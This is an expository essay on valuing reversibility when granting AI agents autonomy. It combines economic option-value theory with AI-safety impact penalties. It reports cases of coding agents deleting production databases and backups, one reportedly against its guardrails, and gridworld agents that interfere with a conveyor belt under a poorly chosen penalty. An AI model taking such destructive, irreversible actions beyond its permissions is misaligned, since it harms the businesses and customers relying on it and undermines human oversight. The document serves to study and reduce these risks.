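# Valuing reversibility when deciding how much autonomy to give AI systems

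## Which decisions are at stake and what it means to undo them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or paying bills. Whoever deploys an agent must decide how much it may do without asking. Only some of these decisions can be reversed, and being able to reverse a decision is valuable because it lets people risk trying more. Economists have studied the value of keeping a choice open while knowledge is still arriving since the 1970s, usually in the context of investments and undeveloped land. AI researchers reached the same problem by studying machines whose stated goals might be wrong.

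Three kinds of decision are at stake. The smallest is approving a single action, as when a coding agent proposes to delete a folder and its user answers yes or no. The next is granting a standing permission, which lets the agent take a kind of action repeatedly without asking each time. The largest is a developer's decision to release a system more widely. In staged deployment, the developer expands a system's users, powers or availability in steps, with a decision at each step.

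People move from the first decision to the second as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default requires approval for each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they are still watching. That is plausible, but an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, so replacing approval with interruption is safe only to the extent that the steps already taken are easy to reverse.

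The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the options for releasing a model from least to most open: no outside use, use inside one application, access through an API (an interface for other programs), permission to fine-tune, and download of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A company can withdraw API access later, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded.

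### Levels of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for undersea teleoperation, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts, and the car industry has its own levels for self-driving. For AI agents, that framework and others borrow a scale from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, who define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The user's role fixes the level:

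1. Operator: the user makes the plans and the agent helps on demand.
2. Collaborator: both plan and work, and the user can take over at any moment.
3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or wants to take a consequential step.
5. Observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

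Feng and colleagues run the same request, a report on the economic effects of generative AI, through all five levels of autonomy with the same model and tools. They therefore treat autonomy as a choice developers make, and a very capable agent can operate at level 1. They see particular problems at level 4, where bored users may approve whatever appears and the agent must judge for itself which steps are consequential.

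The autonomy scale doesn't cover what happens when an action turns out to be wrong. A user who approves a draft and a user who approves a bank transfer are both at level 4. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adds a second scale for what the agent can see and change. It runs from a model that only drafts text, through read-only access, to writing that is easy to roll back (pending records, editable fields) and then to writing that is hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions. The autonomy design determines who approves an action, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself. An agent that only reads new legislation can run at the top level of autonomy with little danger, while a tool that can take irreversible actions may be acceptable if a person triggers every step.

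Approval cannot undo a mistake, and it can prevent one only if it comes before the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) makes this point about checkpoints that appear after a payment has been made or a message delivered. Safin and Balta propose changing the action itself through "write staging", in which the agent writes to a draft layer and a separate step makes the draft official. Until that step, anybody can discard the draft.

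### Undoing a command and undoing its consequences

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's AI incident register entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The hosting company, Railway, first indicated that it could not recover the data but later did, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The recovery undid the deletion, but not the outage or the hours that the founder spent, according to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

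In small cases, too, undoing an action may not undo all its effects. Restoring yesterday's copy of a file brings back the old text but may erase what a colleague wrote this morning. A refund returns the money but not the bank fee, and the customer has still gone a week without the money. A sender can delete a message, but people who have read it still know what it said. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), a study of permission rules for agents, concludes that the existence of an undo command does not justify autonomy. For a claim of restoration to be sound, it requires that someone hold the earlier state, have the authority to restore it and have verified the recovery path. The restoration must also leave later work intact, and the claim must exclude external effects that nobody can reverse.

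Published weights fail that last condition. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined people can still find a stored or rehosted copy. The host of a closed model can also fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model relies on others to install the update. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. They list large benefits of open weights for research, privacy and competition, and don't conclude that developers should keep weights private. They do conclude that tests before release should trigger concern at a lower level of capability than for a closed model,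 which in effect asks developers to give up some benefit because release is final.

### Reversal cost

Writers on agents mostly sort effects into kinds, though their formal definitions differ in detail. An effect is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state exactly, for example by unticking a box on a form that hasn't been submitted (*Task-State Governance*, 2026). It is compensable if the original effect stays but a second action makes the result acceptable. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) gives the examples of sending a correction after an email and cancelling a ticket for a fee. It treats an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost of compensation is prohibitive, as when someone deletes unique data that has no backup.

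Pausable effects are a separate category, in which someone can stop the effect from continuing but what has already happened remains. For example, a developer who withdraws API access ends further misuse through that channel but can't recall text the model has already produced. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) gives a related definition for groups of agents. Under this definition, a group is reversible as long as some authorised intervention can keep the worst-case probability of a specified harm below a set limit while keeping useful service above a set minimum. In a logistics system, that would mean keeping lorries out of a closed region while deliveries continue elsewhere. An off-switch that halts everything meets the first requirement but fails the second, because it also stops the useful deliveries.

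These kinds are less distinct than their definitions suggest, and sources classify even email differently. Anthropic gives a message to a customer as its example of an irreversible action, while Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable. Safin and Balta describe an agent that forwarded incoming documents by email to the responsible unit of a public body, and they classed its emails as reversible, noting that the recipients would catch mistakes. All three may be right about their own case, because whether an email can be undone depends on who receives it and what they do before the correction arrives. The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's best-known figure, which is that its model Claude judged only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled agent actions, or about 8,000, to be irreversible. Classifying email differently could by itself change that share.

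It seems better to estimate an action's reversal cost than to label the action reversible or irreversible. Reversal cost is the money, time and remaining damage involved in returning a situation to an acceptable state, and an action is irreversible when no manageable cost achieves this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility first among five criteria for automating an action because it "converts an error into a cost". For example, after a Claude Code agent deleted the database of the course platform DataTalks.Club, the platform's owner upgraded to a more expensive support plan and Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. The reversal cost was the support plan, a day's delay and any harm the outage caused students.

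Reversing a decision takes time, and the chance to reverse it may expire. At Railway, a customer who deleted a database through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, while the same deletion through the API took effect immediately. It was much harder to reverse through the API only because of how the company had built the two interfaces. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour window.

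Much of the work of undoing an action also has to be done before anything goes wrong. Deleting a database destroys the information that an undo would need, so *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, has each tool save that information just before it acts. The paper found no way to prepare an undo for external mail or payments, so the system holds these back until the agents ahead in the queue have finished. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) coded 435 works and found that only 27 had any rollback mechanism.

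### What the power to undo is worth

Backups, delay windows and draft layers all have drawbacks, and so does waiting. Three ideas help to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits. Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. Discounting gives less weight to benefits that come later. At 5% a year, $105 next year counts the same as $100 today. The value of information is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before choosing. It is zero if nothing they could learn would change the choice.

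Suppose a firm can let an agent merge its duplicate customer records, a one-off job worth $100,000. There is a 10% chance that the agent has a flaw that would destroy good records, at a loss of $600,000. The expected value of going ahead today is

0.9 × $100,000 − 0.1 × $600,000 = $30,000.

Suppose also that experience at other firms will show within a year, for certain, whether the flaw exists. A firm that waits will go ahead only if the agent is sound, so the expected value of waiting, discounted at 5%, is

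0.9 × $100,000 ÷ 1.05 ≈ $85,700.

The information is worth $60,000 and the delay costs about $4,300, so waiting is clearly better. If the firm has a backup that limits the damage to a repair bill of $20,000, going ahead today is worth $90,000 − $2,000 = $88,000, which is more than waiting is worth. The two choices are equally good when reversal costs about $43,000. The backup is worth $58,000 to a firm that has to decide today but only about $2,300 to one that can wait, so the value of being able to undo a decision depends on what else the firm could do.

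The figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the firm learns more while it waits. If the flaw could be found only by running the agent, the firm would learn nothing from a year's delay. The second is that someone can put a number on the loss. *Metis AI* (2026), an essay on work that resists automation, objects that expected-value reasoning gives too little weight to irreversible consequences because it treats an unfolding commitment as a single calculation. That is a fair criticism of the $30,000 figure, which ignores the chance to decide later, but the comparison with waiting already includes that chance. The essay's other argument, which is harder to answer, draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that when stakes are irreversible, the worst outcomes should get disproportionate weight. Where the loss has no credible upper limit, as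 some fear for the release of a dangerous model, the result only reflects a guess about the size of the loss, and most of the people who would bear it have no say in that guess.

There are several approaches to deciding how much expected benefit people should give up to keep the ability to undo a decision. Economists would value that ability as an option, which is worth more when there is more left to learn. Some AI researchers would build the tradeoff into the agent by reducing its reward when it changes what remains achievable afterwards. Others would keep the agent uncertain about what people want, so that letting them stop it serves its own goal. Engineers of agent software tend to skip the valuation and sort actions into classes, with a compulsory check before any that nobody can reverse. Critics of this caution answer that delay also does harm, and that people should often refuse to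 give up benefits for reversibility.

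## Pricing the ability to undo as an option

The best argument for pricing the ability to undo is that the calculation requires few assumptions. It assumes only that somebody will know more later and cannot use that knowledge if they have already made an irreversible choice. It does not require risk aversion or pessimism about AI. The price also limits how much a firm will spend on reversibility. A firm that values an undo at $30,000 will not pay $40,000 for it, but without an estimate it has no obvious point at which to stop spending.

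### Land that nobody can restore

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) is about the loss of natural environments. It begins with another economist's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of probability as certain. Claude Henry published the same central result that year and named it the "irreversibility effect".

Fisher and Hanemann (1989) set out the argument in simpler notation in *Option Value*. A planner decides how much of a tract of wild land to develop now and how much to develop later, and development is permanent. The planner knows the benefits for the first period but not for the second, because some plant on the land may turn out to have medicinal uses. Suppose two planners have the same land and beliefs, but only one will learn the second-period benefits before making the second decision.

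If they develop now, the planner who will learn and the planner who won't can expect the same result, because neither has a decision left that knowledge could improve. If they wait, the planner who will learn can pick the better use of the land in each possible case, so the value of waiting is the average of those best results. The planner who won't learn has to pick one use for all cases and can expect only the best average result. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the best results is never lower than the best average result. The prospect of learning therefore adds only to the value of waiting, so a planner who expects to learn should be slower to build.

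The planner in this argument is risk-neutral, meaning that a sure $50 and an even chance of $100 or nothing are equally attractive. Fisher (1997) recounts in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that an older notion of option value depended on risk aversion and could be negative. To distinguish theirs from the older notion, Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value" for the value of what the planner will learn, given that nobody has yet taken the irreversible step. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, left this value out by replacing the uncertain future benefits with an expected value.

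### A permission for two periods

Suppose a wholesaler is considering whether to give an agent a standing permission to order stock from suppliers. The firm looks two periods ahead and does not discount. All sums are in thousands of dollars. With probability 0.8 the agent is reliable and earns 100 a period. Otherwise it has a flaw and loses 250 a period. After the first period the firm will find out which kind of agent it has, whether or not it has granted the permission, because other wholesalers already use the same one. One period of use has an expected value of

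0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 250 = 30.

| Choice | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant now, irrevocably | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Wait without learning, then grant | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Grant now, revocable at cost c | 30 | 80 − 0.2c | 110 − 0.2c |

The grant might be irrevocable because the firm closes its purchasing department and could never rebuild it. A firm that waits to learn whether the agent is reliable earns nothing at first, then grants the permission only if it is, which gives 0.8 × 100 = 80. If the firm can revoke the permission, it keeps a reliable agent and pays the reversal cost c to remove a flawed one. That cost covers hiring buyers again and cancelling standing orders. Paying it does not recover the 250 that a flawed agent has already lost in the first period.

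These totals give the following prices:

- The quasi-option value is 80 − 30 = 50, the gain from learning for a firm that waits.
- The option value is 80 − 60 = 20, the gain from being able to postpone the commitment, compared with having to decide now or never.
- A free undo (c = 0) is worth 110 − 80 = 30 to a firm that could otherwise wait.
- Granting now and waiting are equally good when 110 − 0.2c = 80, so waiting wins once the reversal cost exceeds 150.

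A free undo is worth exactly one period's expected profit because, although waiting also lets the firm act on what it learns, only the undo lets it use the agent in the meantime. As with the backup of the customer records, the undo is worth more to a firm that has to decide today. That firm gains 50 from it, because its alternative is an irrevocable grant worth 60.

The same arithmetic applies to partial improvements. If reversal costs 200, a revocable grant is worth 70, so the wholesaler would wait and expect 80. If it could halve the reversal cost by keeping a few of its buyers, the grant would be worth 90 and the firm should go ahead. Keeping the buyers is therefore worth 10. It saves 100 if the agent turns out to be flawed, but that happens only one time in five, and without the saving the firm would have waited and still expected 80. Increases in the reversal cost above 250 make no further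 difference, because the firm would rather bear the second-period loss from a flawed agent than pay to end it, which makes the permission irrevocable in practice.

At the other extreme, if undoing is free, the calculation is unnecessary. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, a paper on capital that firms can resell without loss, concludes that uncertainty has no effect on the timing of fully reversible investment. The wholesaler would only need to ask whether the coming period has a positive expected value.

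### Two option values and two decision rules

*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) separates quasi-option value from the ordinary value of information, with which it is easily confused. Quasi-option value is what the knowledge is worth if the firm waits, even when waiting is not its best choice. With no prospect of learning, the wholesaler would grant the permission now and expect 60. With that prospect it waits and expects 80, so the knowledge is worth 20 to it. The quasi-option value is 50, which is what the knowledge would be worth to a firm that had already decided to wait. If the agent were reliable with probability 0.9, granting now would be worth 130 and waiting to learn would be worth 90. The firm would then grant the permission with or without the prospect of learning, so the knowledge would be worth nothing to it, although the quasi-option value would still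 be 25.

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared the opportunity to invest with a financial call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy an asset at a set price. Investing uses up the option, and losing it is a cost that the usual accounts leave out. Their option value is the 20 in the example.

Fisher thought that this value and quasi-option value were the same. He argued that knowledge is valuable only if the firm can postpone, and that postponing is valuable only if the firm will learn. He wrote out both formulas, cancelled their common terms and arrived at the same expression. But the terms cancel only if waiting is the best choice both with and without learning. The wholesaler would wait if it expected to learn but grant the permission at once if it did not, so the terms do not cancel, and the two values are 20 and 50.

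Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact relation, building on a correction that Mensink and Requate had published in 2005. It needs one more quantity, which Traeger calls the simple option value: the gain from being able to act in the second period instead of never, with nothing learned. For the wholesaler that is 30 − 0 = 30. The net present value is what an irrevocable grant now is worth compared with never granting the permission, which is 60. Then

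option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − net present value = 50 + 30 − 60 = 20.

This form holds when the net present value is positive and waiting is the better choice. If committing now is better, the option value is zero, because nobody who has the option to postpone is obliged to use it. If the net present value is negative, Traeger subtracts nothing, since a firm facing a now-or-never choice would refuse.

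The two option values require different decision rules:

- Using quasi-option value, the firm should add it to the simple option value and grant the permission now only if the net present value is greater than that total. Here 60 is less than 80, so it should wait.
- Using option value, the firm should wait whenever the option value is above zero. If it is zero, the firm falls back on the usual rule and grants the permission if the net present value is positive.

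Mixing the rules can easily lead to the wrong decision. One analyst might compare the net present value of 60 directly with the quasi-option value of 50 and recommend granting the permission because 60 is larger. Another might treat the option value of 20 as a charge, subtract it from 60, and recommend the same because 40 is positive. Either mistake would cost the firm 20. Traeger finds option value the more straightforward guide to the decision, and the other pair of values more useful for showing the tradeoff. The pair is probably better in a dispute over a permission, because people who disagree about a delay often disagree about how much anyone will learn from it, and the quasi-option value isolates the value of that learning.

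### Why later profits drop out

An irrevocable grant and a wait have a term in common:

grant now = 30 + (0.8 × 100) − (0.2 × 250)

wait = 0.8 × 100

The firm collects the second-period profit from a reliable agent whether it commits now or later, so that profit appears in both lines and cancels out. The difference between granting autonomy now and waiting is 30 − 50 = −20, so waiting is worth 20 more. If a reliable agent earned 1,000 in the second period instead of 100, granting autonomy now would be worth 780 and waiting 800, still a difference of 20.

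*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) turned this into a general rule. An investor should make an irreversible commitment only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the mistake's expected size. For the wholesaler, delay costs 30, the first period's expected profit, and the expected loss from a mistake is 0.2 × 250 = 50, so it should wait. Making bad outcomes worse or more likely strengthens the case for waiting, but changes among the good outcomes don't affect it. Bernanke showed that this is true even for investors who enjoy risk. Economists now call it the bad news principle, and *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* extends it to investment thresholds, which may not change when only the highest profits do.

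Under this rule, a large net present value is not enough to justify granting the agent a permission now. Bernanke notes that an investor may be right to make a barely profitable investment at once while deferring a hugely profitable one. The benefits that favour acting now are those the firm would lose while it waited. Discounting strengthens the case for acting now, and if the wholesaler valued second-period money at less than 60% of first-period money, it would do better to grant the permission immediately.

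Bernanke also describes an important exception. Investors are choosing between machines that use a lot of energy and machines that save it, without knowing whether an oil cartel will last. They may sensibly hold idle money, even though it yields nothing and every machine yields something, because whichever machine they buy could turn out to be the wrong one. Raising the returns on all the machines, by very different multiples, could even stop investment. The same applies to a permission if granting it shuts out alternatives, for example by tying the firm to one supplier's agent for years. The profits the firm would have made from a better agent that appears later then count as part of the loss from the mistake, and they no longer cancel out.

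Bernanke also observes that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if nobody will reduce it soon. The OECD states the same condition in its account of cost-benefit analysis, where uncertainty and irreversibility change the rule only if there is an opportunity to learn. The wholesaler's case shows how much learning is needed. Suppose news from other firms reveals only some of the flawed agents and never casts doubt on a reliable one. If it reveals 60% of the flawed agents, the quasi-option value falls from 50 to 30 and waiting is worth 60, the same as committing. If it reveals half, waiting is worth 55 and the firm should commit. Delaying to run weak tests can therefore be worse than not delaying. This assumes that the news arrives whether or not the firm uses the agent. Bernanke mentions that learning by doing may instead give investors a reason to start.

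### A threshold for a value that keeps moving

In the two-period example all the news comes at once. Dixit and Pindyck also treat the case in which the value of a project keeps changing and the investor can commit at any time. Call the project's current value V and the cost of starting it I, which the investor cannot recover. The usual rule is to invest when V is at least I. Their rule is to commit when

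V ≥ I × b/(b − 1), where

b = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √( ((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ² ).

Here r is the interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of V's percentage changes over a year. The payout rate δ is the share of V that the owner of a running project receives each year and that an investor gives up by waiting.

The number b comes from the value of the unused right to invest. For a risk-neutral investor, this value must grow on average at the interest rate for as long as holding the right makes sense, so it has the form A × Vᵇ, where A is a constant and b is the solution greater than 1 of ½σ²b(b − 1) + (r − δ)b − r = 0. At the threshold, the right must be worth V − I, which is what the investor gets by using it. The two values must also change at the same rate as V moves, or the investor could gain by committing slightly earlier or later. Together these conditions give the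 multiple b/(b − 1).

If the interest rate and payout rate are both 4% and volatility is 20%, b is 2 and the multiple is also 2. A project that costs $100,000 to start should be worth $200,000 before anyone commits to it. At 40% volatility the multiple is about 3.7, and at 10% it is about 1.4. Doubling the payout rate to 8%, with volatility at 20%, lowers the multiple to about 1.4, about as much as halving volatility does.

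For the wholesaler, V would be the present value of what it expects the permission to earn, after allowing for the agent's ordinary mistakes. The starting cost I would be what the firm spends on granting the permission and cannot recover by revoking it, such as severance pay and the work of connecting suppliers' systems to the agent. Volatility would be how much the firm's estimate of V moves in a year, as it hears about failures elsewhere or as prices change. The payout rate would be the share of V lost by waiting a year, which could be very high for an agent that will soon be obsolete. If a year's delay loses a third of the value, the multiple is only about 1.3 even at 40% volatility. Rapid progress in AI therefore raises the threshold by making values harder to predict, but also lowers it by shortening the time in which any one permission earns money.

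The analogy is weak in several places, most seriously in the size of the possible loss. In this model V can fall towards zero but never below it, so an investor can lose at most I. An agent with permission to place orders can lose many times what the firm spent setting it up. Without correction, the multiple would be too low for the permissions that worry people most. V also moves in small steps in the model, whereas an agent may work smoothly for months and then delete a database in seconds. A firm that estimated volatility from the smooth months would get a low figure and therefore a low threshold.

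The price of copper will be as unpredictable in ten years as it is now, whereas doubt about whether an agent has a particular flaw shrinks as evidence comes in, then returns when the developer replaces the underlying model. A mine's owner also bears most of the loss if the price of copper falls, while an agent's mistakes may harm customers or strangers. A firm that leaves their losses out of V will set its threshold too low. Waiting can also harm outsiders, sometimes irreversibly, and the payout rate would have to include that harm.

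The formula is more useful as a corrective than as a source of figures when a firm is deciding whether to grant a permission. It shows that, under ordinary assumptions, a risk-neutral firm should require benefits of twice the unrecoverable cost, whereas many firms would accept any surplus.

### When better information does not favour flexibility

The wholesaler faces a yes-or-no choice, but many permissions come in degrees. A firm can let an agent spend up to $500 an order or up to $50,000. Arrow and Fisher's result does not automatically apply to such permissions, and Hanemann warned that some of his conclusions need changing when the range of choices is continuous.

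Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, analyses the general case. A person makes a first choice, receives a message about the unknown state of the world, and then makes a second choice. One message is more informative than another if everyone who could use it would do at least as well with it. The effect of better information on the first choice depends on how the value of slightly increasing that choice varies with the person's later beliefs. Better information spreads those beliefs further apart. If the value is a convex function of beliefs (one that curves upwards), this spreading raises its average, so the person should choose more in the first period. If the function is concave, the person should choose less, and if it is neither, better information can move the first choice in either direction.

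Epstein confirms that better information always favours keeping the choice open when the decision is yes-or-no. The result also holds for a planner who can pave any fraction of a stretch of farmland but can never turn road back into farm. The planner should leave more land unpaved if more information is coming. A spending limit that a firm can raise but never lower has the same structure. If raising the limit brings diminishing returns and each period's benefit depends only on the limit then in force, the firm should start with a lower limit when it expects to learn more.

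Saving is different because a person who will soon know more about investment returns does not always save more in the meantime, even though money spent is gone. Epstein finds that the effect depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. If it is below 1, better information leads to more saving. If it is above 1, better information leads to less saving, because the person will invest better later, needs to worry less about the future, and can afford to spend more today. At exactly 1, the information makes no difference.

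The prospect of better information can also raise or lower a firm's order for machinery. In Epstein's model, the firm orders machines first and hires workers later, when it knows more about the price of its product. The prospect of better information leads it to order fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, but may lead it to order more if they can't, because it would need the machines to take advantage of a high price. Similarly, a firm that must connect its systems to an agent before delegating work to it may have good reason to spend more on those connections while it waits to learn how much to delegate, even though it can't recover the money.

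Economists have argued since then about how common the exceptions are. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider a product whose use may do damage later, while science gradually reveals how much. They find that expected scientific progress justifies cutting back earlier only if people's prudence, roughly how strongly they want to save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their risk aversion. They call that condition restrictive but plausible. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that such conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so the effect can hold without them. They argue that the exceptions are rather special and probably unimportant in practice. Their case rests partly on a broader definition of the effect, which requires only that better information move the first choice closer to the most flexible option.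 *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concedes that the effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, but finds that it holds if information is worth more to those who have kept more flexibility.

None of this affects the yes-or-no decision, for which the proof takes a few lines and needs no assumption about risk. It matters more for governments or developers deciding how far to expand a technology whose damage builds up over time. They cannot assume that expecting to know more soon is a reason to do less now, because that knowledge may also help them cope with the damage later.

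### Estimating the inputs

Fisher and Hanemann tried the calculation on a real plant, a perennial wild relative of maize found by botanists in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Plant breeders might use it to develop a maize crop that does not need replanting every year. The estimate required supply and demand curves for American maize, a guess at how far a new variety could lower costs, and a probability distribution for its success. Fisher and Hanemann took the curves from earlier work and assumed most of the rest, including a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any benefit at all. Expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for developing the land and $0.76 billion for preserving it. The quasi-option value was still $328 million, so a planner should develop only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. Fisher and Hanemann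 acknowledge that they were cheating a little, since the plant had already been found and a real planner would not have known it was there.

Fisher and Hanemann also suggest asking decision-makers directly how much they would pay for information about future benefits that arrives before the next decision, provided they keep the choice open until then. A manager could answer that question about an AI agent. But people often say they would pay much less for something than they would accept to go without it, and Fisher and Hanemann expect the same gap here.

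Option theory has matched investment decisions fairly well where its inputs are easier to observe. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* finds that it fits the capacity decisions of Canadian copper mines well, while the data reject the ordinary net present value rule. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* reports that American manufacturers invest less when uncertainty is greater, as the theory of irreversible investment suggests. But copper's volatility can be measured from a long record of market prices, whereas an AI agent's permission to place orders has no market price and the record of any one model is short.

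Some errors in the estimates make little difference to the payoff. The wholesaler should wait if the probability that the agent is reliable is 0.80 and commit, even irrevocably, if it is above 0.83. No test could reliably distinguish 0.80 from 0.83, but the two choices are worth almost the same near 0.83. At 0.85, an irrevocable grant is worth 95 and waiting is worth 85, so a firm that waited by mistake would lose 10.

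Misjudging the size of the loss can cost far more. Suppose a flawed agent would lose 1,000 a period instead of 250. An irrevocable grant would then be worth −240, while waiting would still be worth 80, because the firm would learn whether the agent was flawed before committing. An early grant with a free undo would be worth −40, because the firm would be exposed for the whole first period before learning whether it needed to undo the grant. For a firm that can wait, a free undo is worth 80 minus one-fifth of the first-period loss from a flawed agent, so it is worth nothing once that loss reaches 400.

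## Penalising the agent for closing off possibilities

The wholesaler priced one permission with one known flaw. But once a firm grants such a permission, the agent takes thousands of smaller actions that nobody prices, and nobody can list in advance all the damage they might do. Some AI researchers have therefore tried to build caution into the agent's objective, so that the agent gives up some reward to avoid closing off possibilities.

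*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) bases its case on how much designers leave out of the reward. It gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward didn't mention the equipment. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment stays broken. The paper treats design as a repeated game in which people state a goal, watch the agent pursue it and then correct the goal. Mistakes are tolerable as long as the agent can still do well on the corrected goal. Under the approach the paper calls conservative agency, the agent pursues the stated goal while preserving its ability to pursue others, and it doesn't need to know which correction is coming.

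In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when it takes an irreversible action. Banning such actions would be simpler but too strict. They point out that nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, whereas an agent crossing a room can walk around a vase. The reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the second or two saved by walking through the vase does not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

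### States, rewards and Q-values

These methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state is a full description of the situation, such as where the robot and every box are. Each action leads to a new state and earns a reward, a number set by a rule the designers write. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent could collect from there by acting as well as possible. The Q-value of an action is the same total for an agent that takes that action first and acts as well as possible afterwards.

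Suppose an agent is two steps from a goal that gives a reward of 1 on arrival, and γ is 0.9. Stepping towards the goal has a Q-value of 0.9, because the reward comes with the following step. Waiting one turn has a Q-value of 0.81, and stepping away about 0.73.

The same calculation works for goals that the agent is not pursuing. A cleaning robot has no reason to stack boxes, but its designers can still ask how well it could stack them from where it is now. That figure is its attainable utility for stacking. An impact penalty uses figures like this to measure how far the agent has moved the world from a baseline, the situation with which its effects are compared:

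adjusted reward = task reward − weight × deviation from the baseline.

The designer has to choose the measure of deviation, the baseline and the weight, and a bad choice of any of them can make the agent behave worse than it would without a penalty.

### Pushing a box against a wall or into a corner

The obvious measure of deviation is whether the agent could return to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability and show that it is insensitive to the magnitude of irreversible effects. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

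Their alternative, relative reachability, asks how many other states the agent has put out of reach. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. It is the average of γ raised to the power N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs by the best route. Without discounting, it is simply the probability that the agent can ever get there. The deviation is then

(1/|S|) × Σ max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 ),

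where the sum runs over every state s and |S| is the number of states. States that have become harder to reach add to the penalty, and states that have become easier to reach add nothing.

A robot is in an empty room of four by four squares, with a box on one of the four central squares. It can push the box but can't pull it. To keep the arithmetic short, we count only the box's sixteen possible positions and ignore discounting. From a central square, the robot can get the box to any of the sixteen. Once the box is against a wall, the robot can't get behind it to push it back into the room. It can only slide the box along that wall, so four positions remain. If the box reaches a corner, the robot can't move it at all.

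| Where the box ends up | Positions still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another central square | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a wall | 4 | 1 | 12/16 = 0.75 |
| In a corner | 1 | 1 | 15/16 ≈ 0.94 |

Suppose the designers want the centre clear. They set a reward of 50 for moving the box against a wall and 52 for moving it into a corner, where it is slightly more out of the way. Without a penalty, the robot chooses the corner. An unreachability penalty doesn't change this, because it is the same for both. With a relative reachability penalty of weight β, applied once, the wall is worth 50 − 0.75β and the corner 52 − 0.94β. The robot prefers the wall when β is above about 10.7, and it leaves the box alone when β is above about 66.7. If the designers then discover that the box is blocking a socket, a robot that chose the wall can still slide the box along it.

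Krakovna and colleagues tested a similar case in a gridworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves one square at a time. On the shortest path to the goal, the agent pushes a box into a corner. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box somewhere it can still recover it. The results were averaged over 20 runs and scaled so that 1 is the behaviour the designers want and 0 is the behaviour they want to avoid. Agents with no penalty or an unreachability penalty scored 0, and agents with a relative reachability penalty scored close to 1.

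### Choosing a baseline

The starting state is a natural baseline in the empty room, where nothing moves unless the robot moves it, but it works badly when other things are changing. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, nobody can restore the starting state, so an agent penalised for any departure from that state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. The agent did worse with the penalty than without it, scoring 0 with relative reachability and the starting-state baseline, and 0.8 with no penalty.

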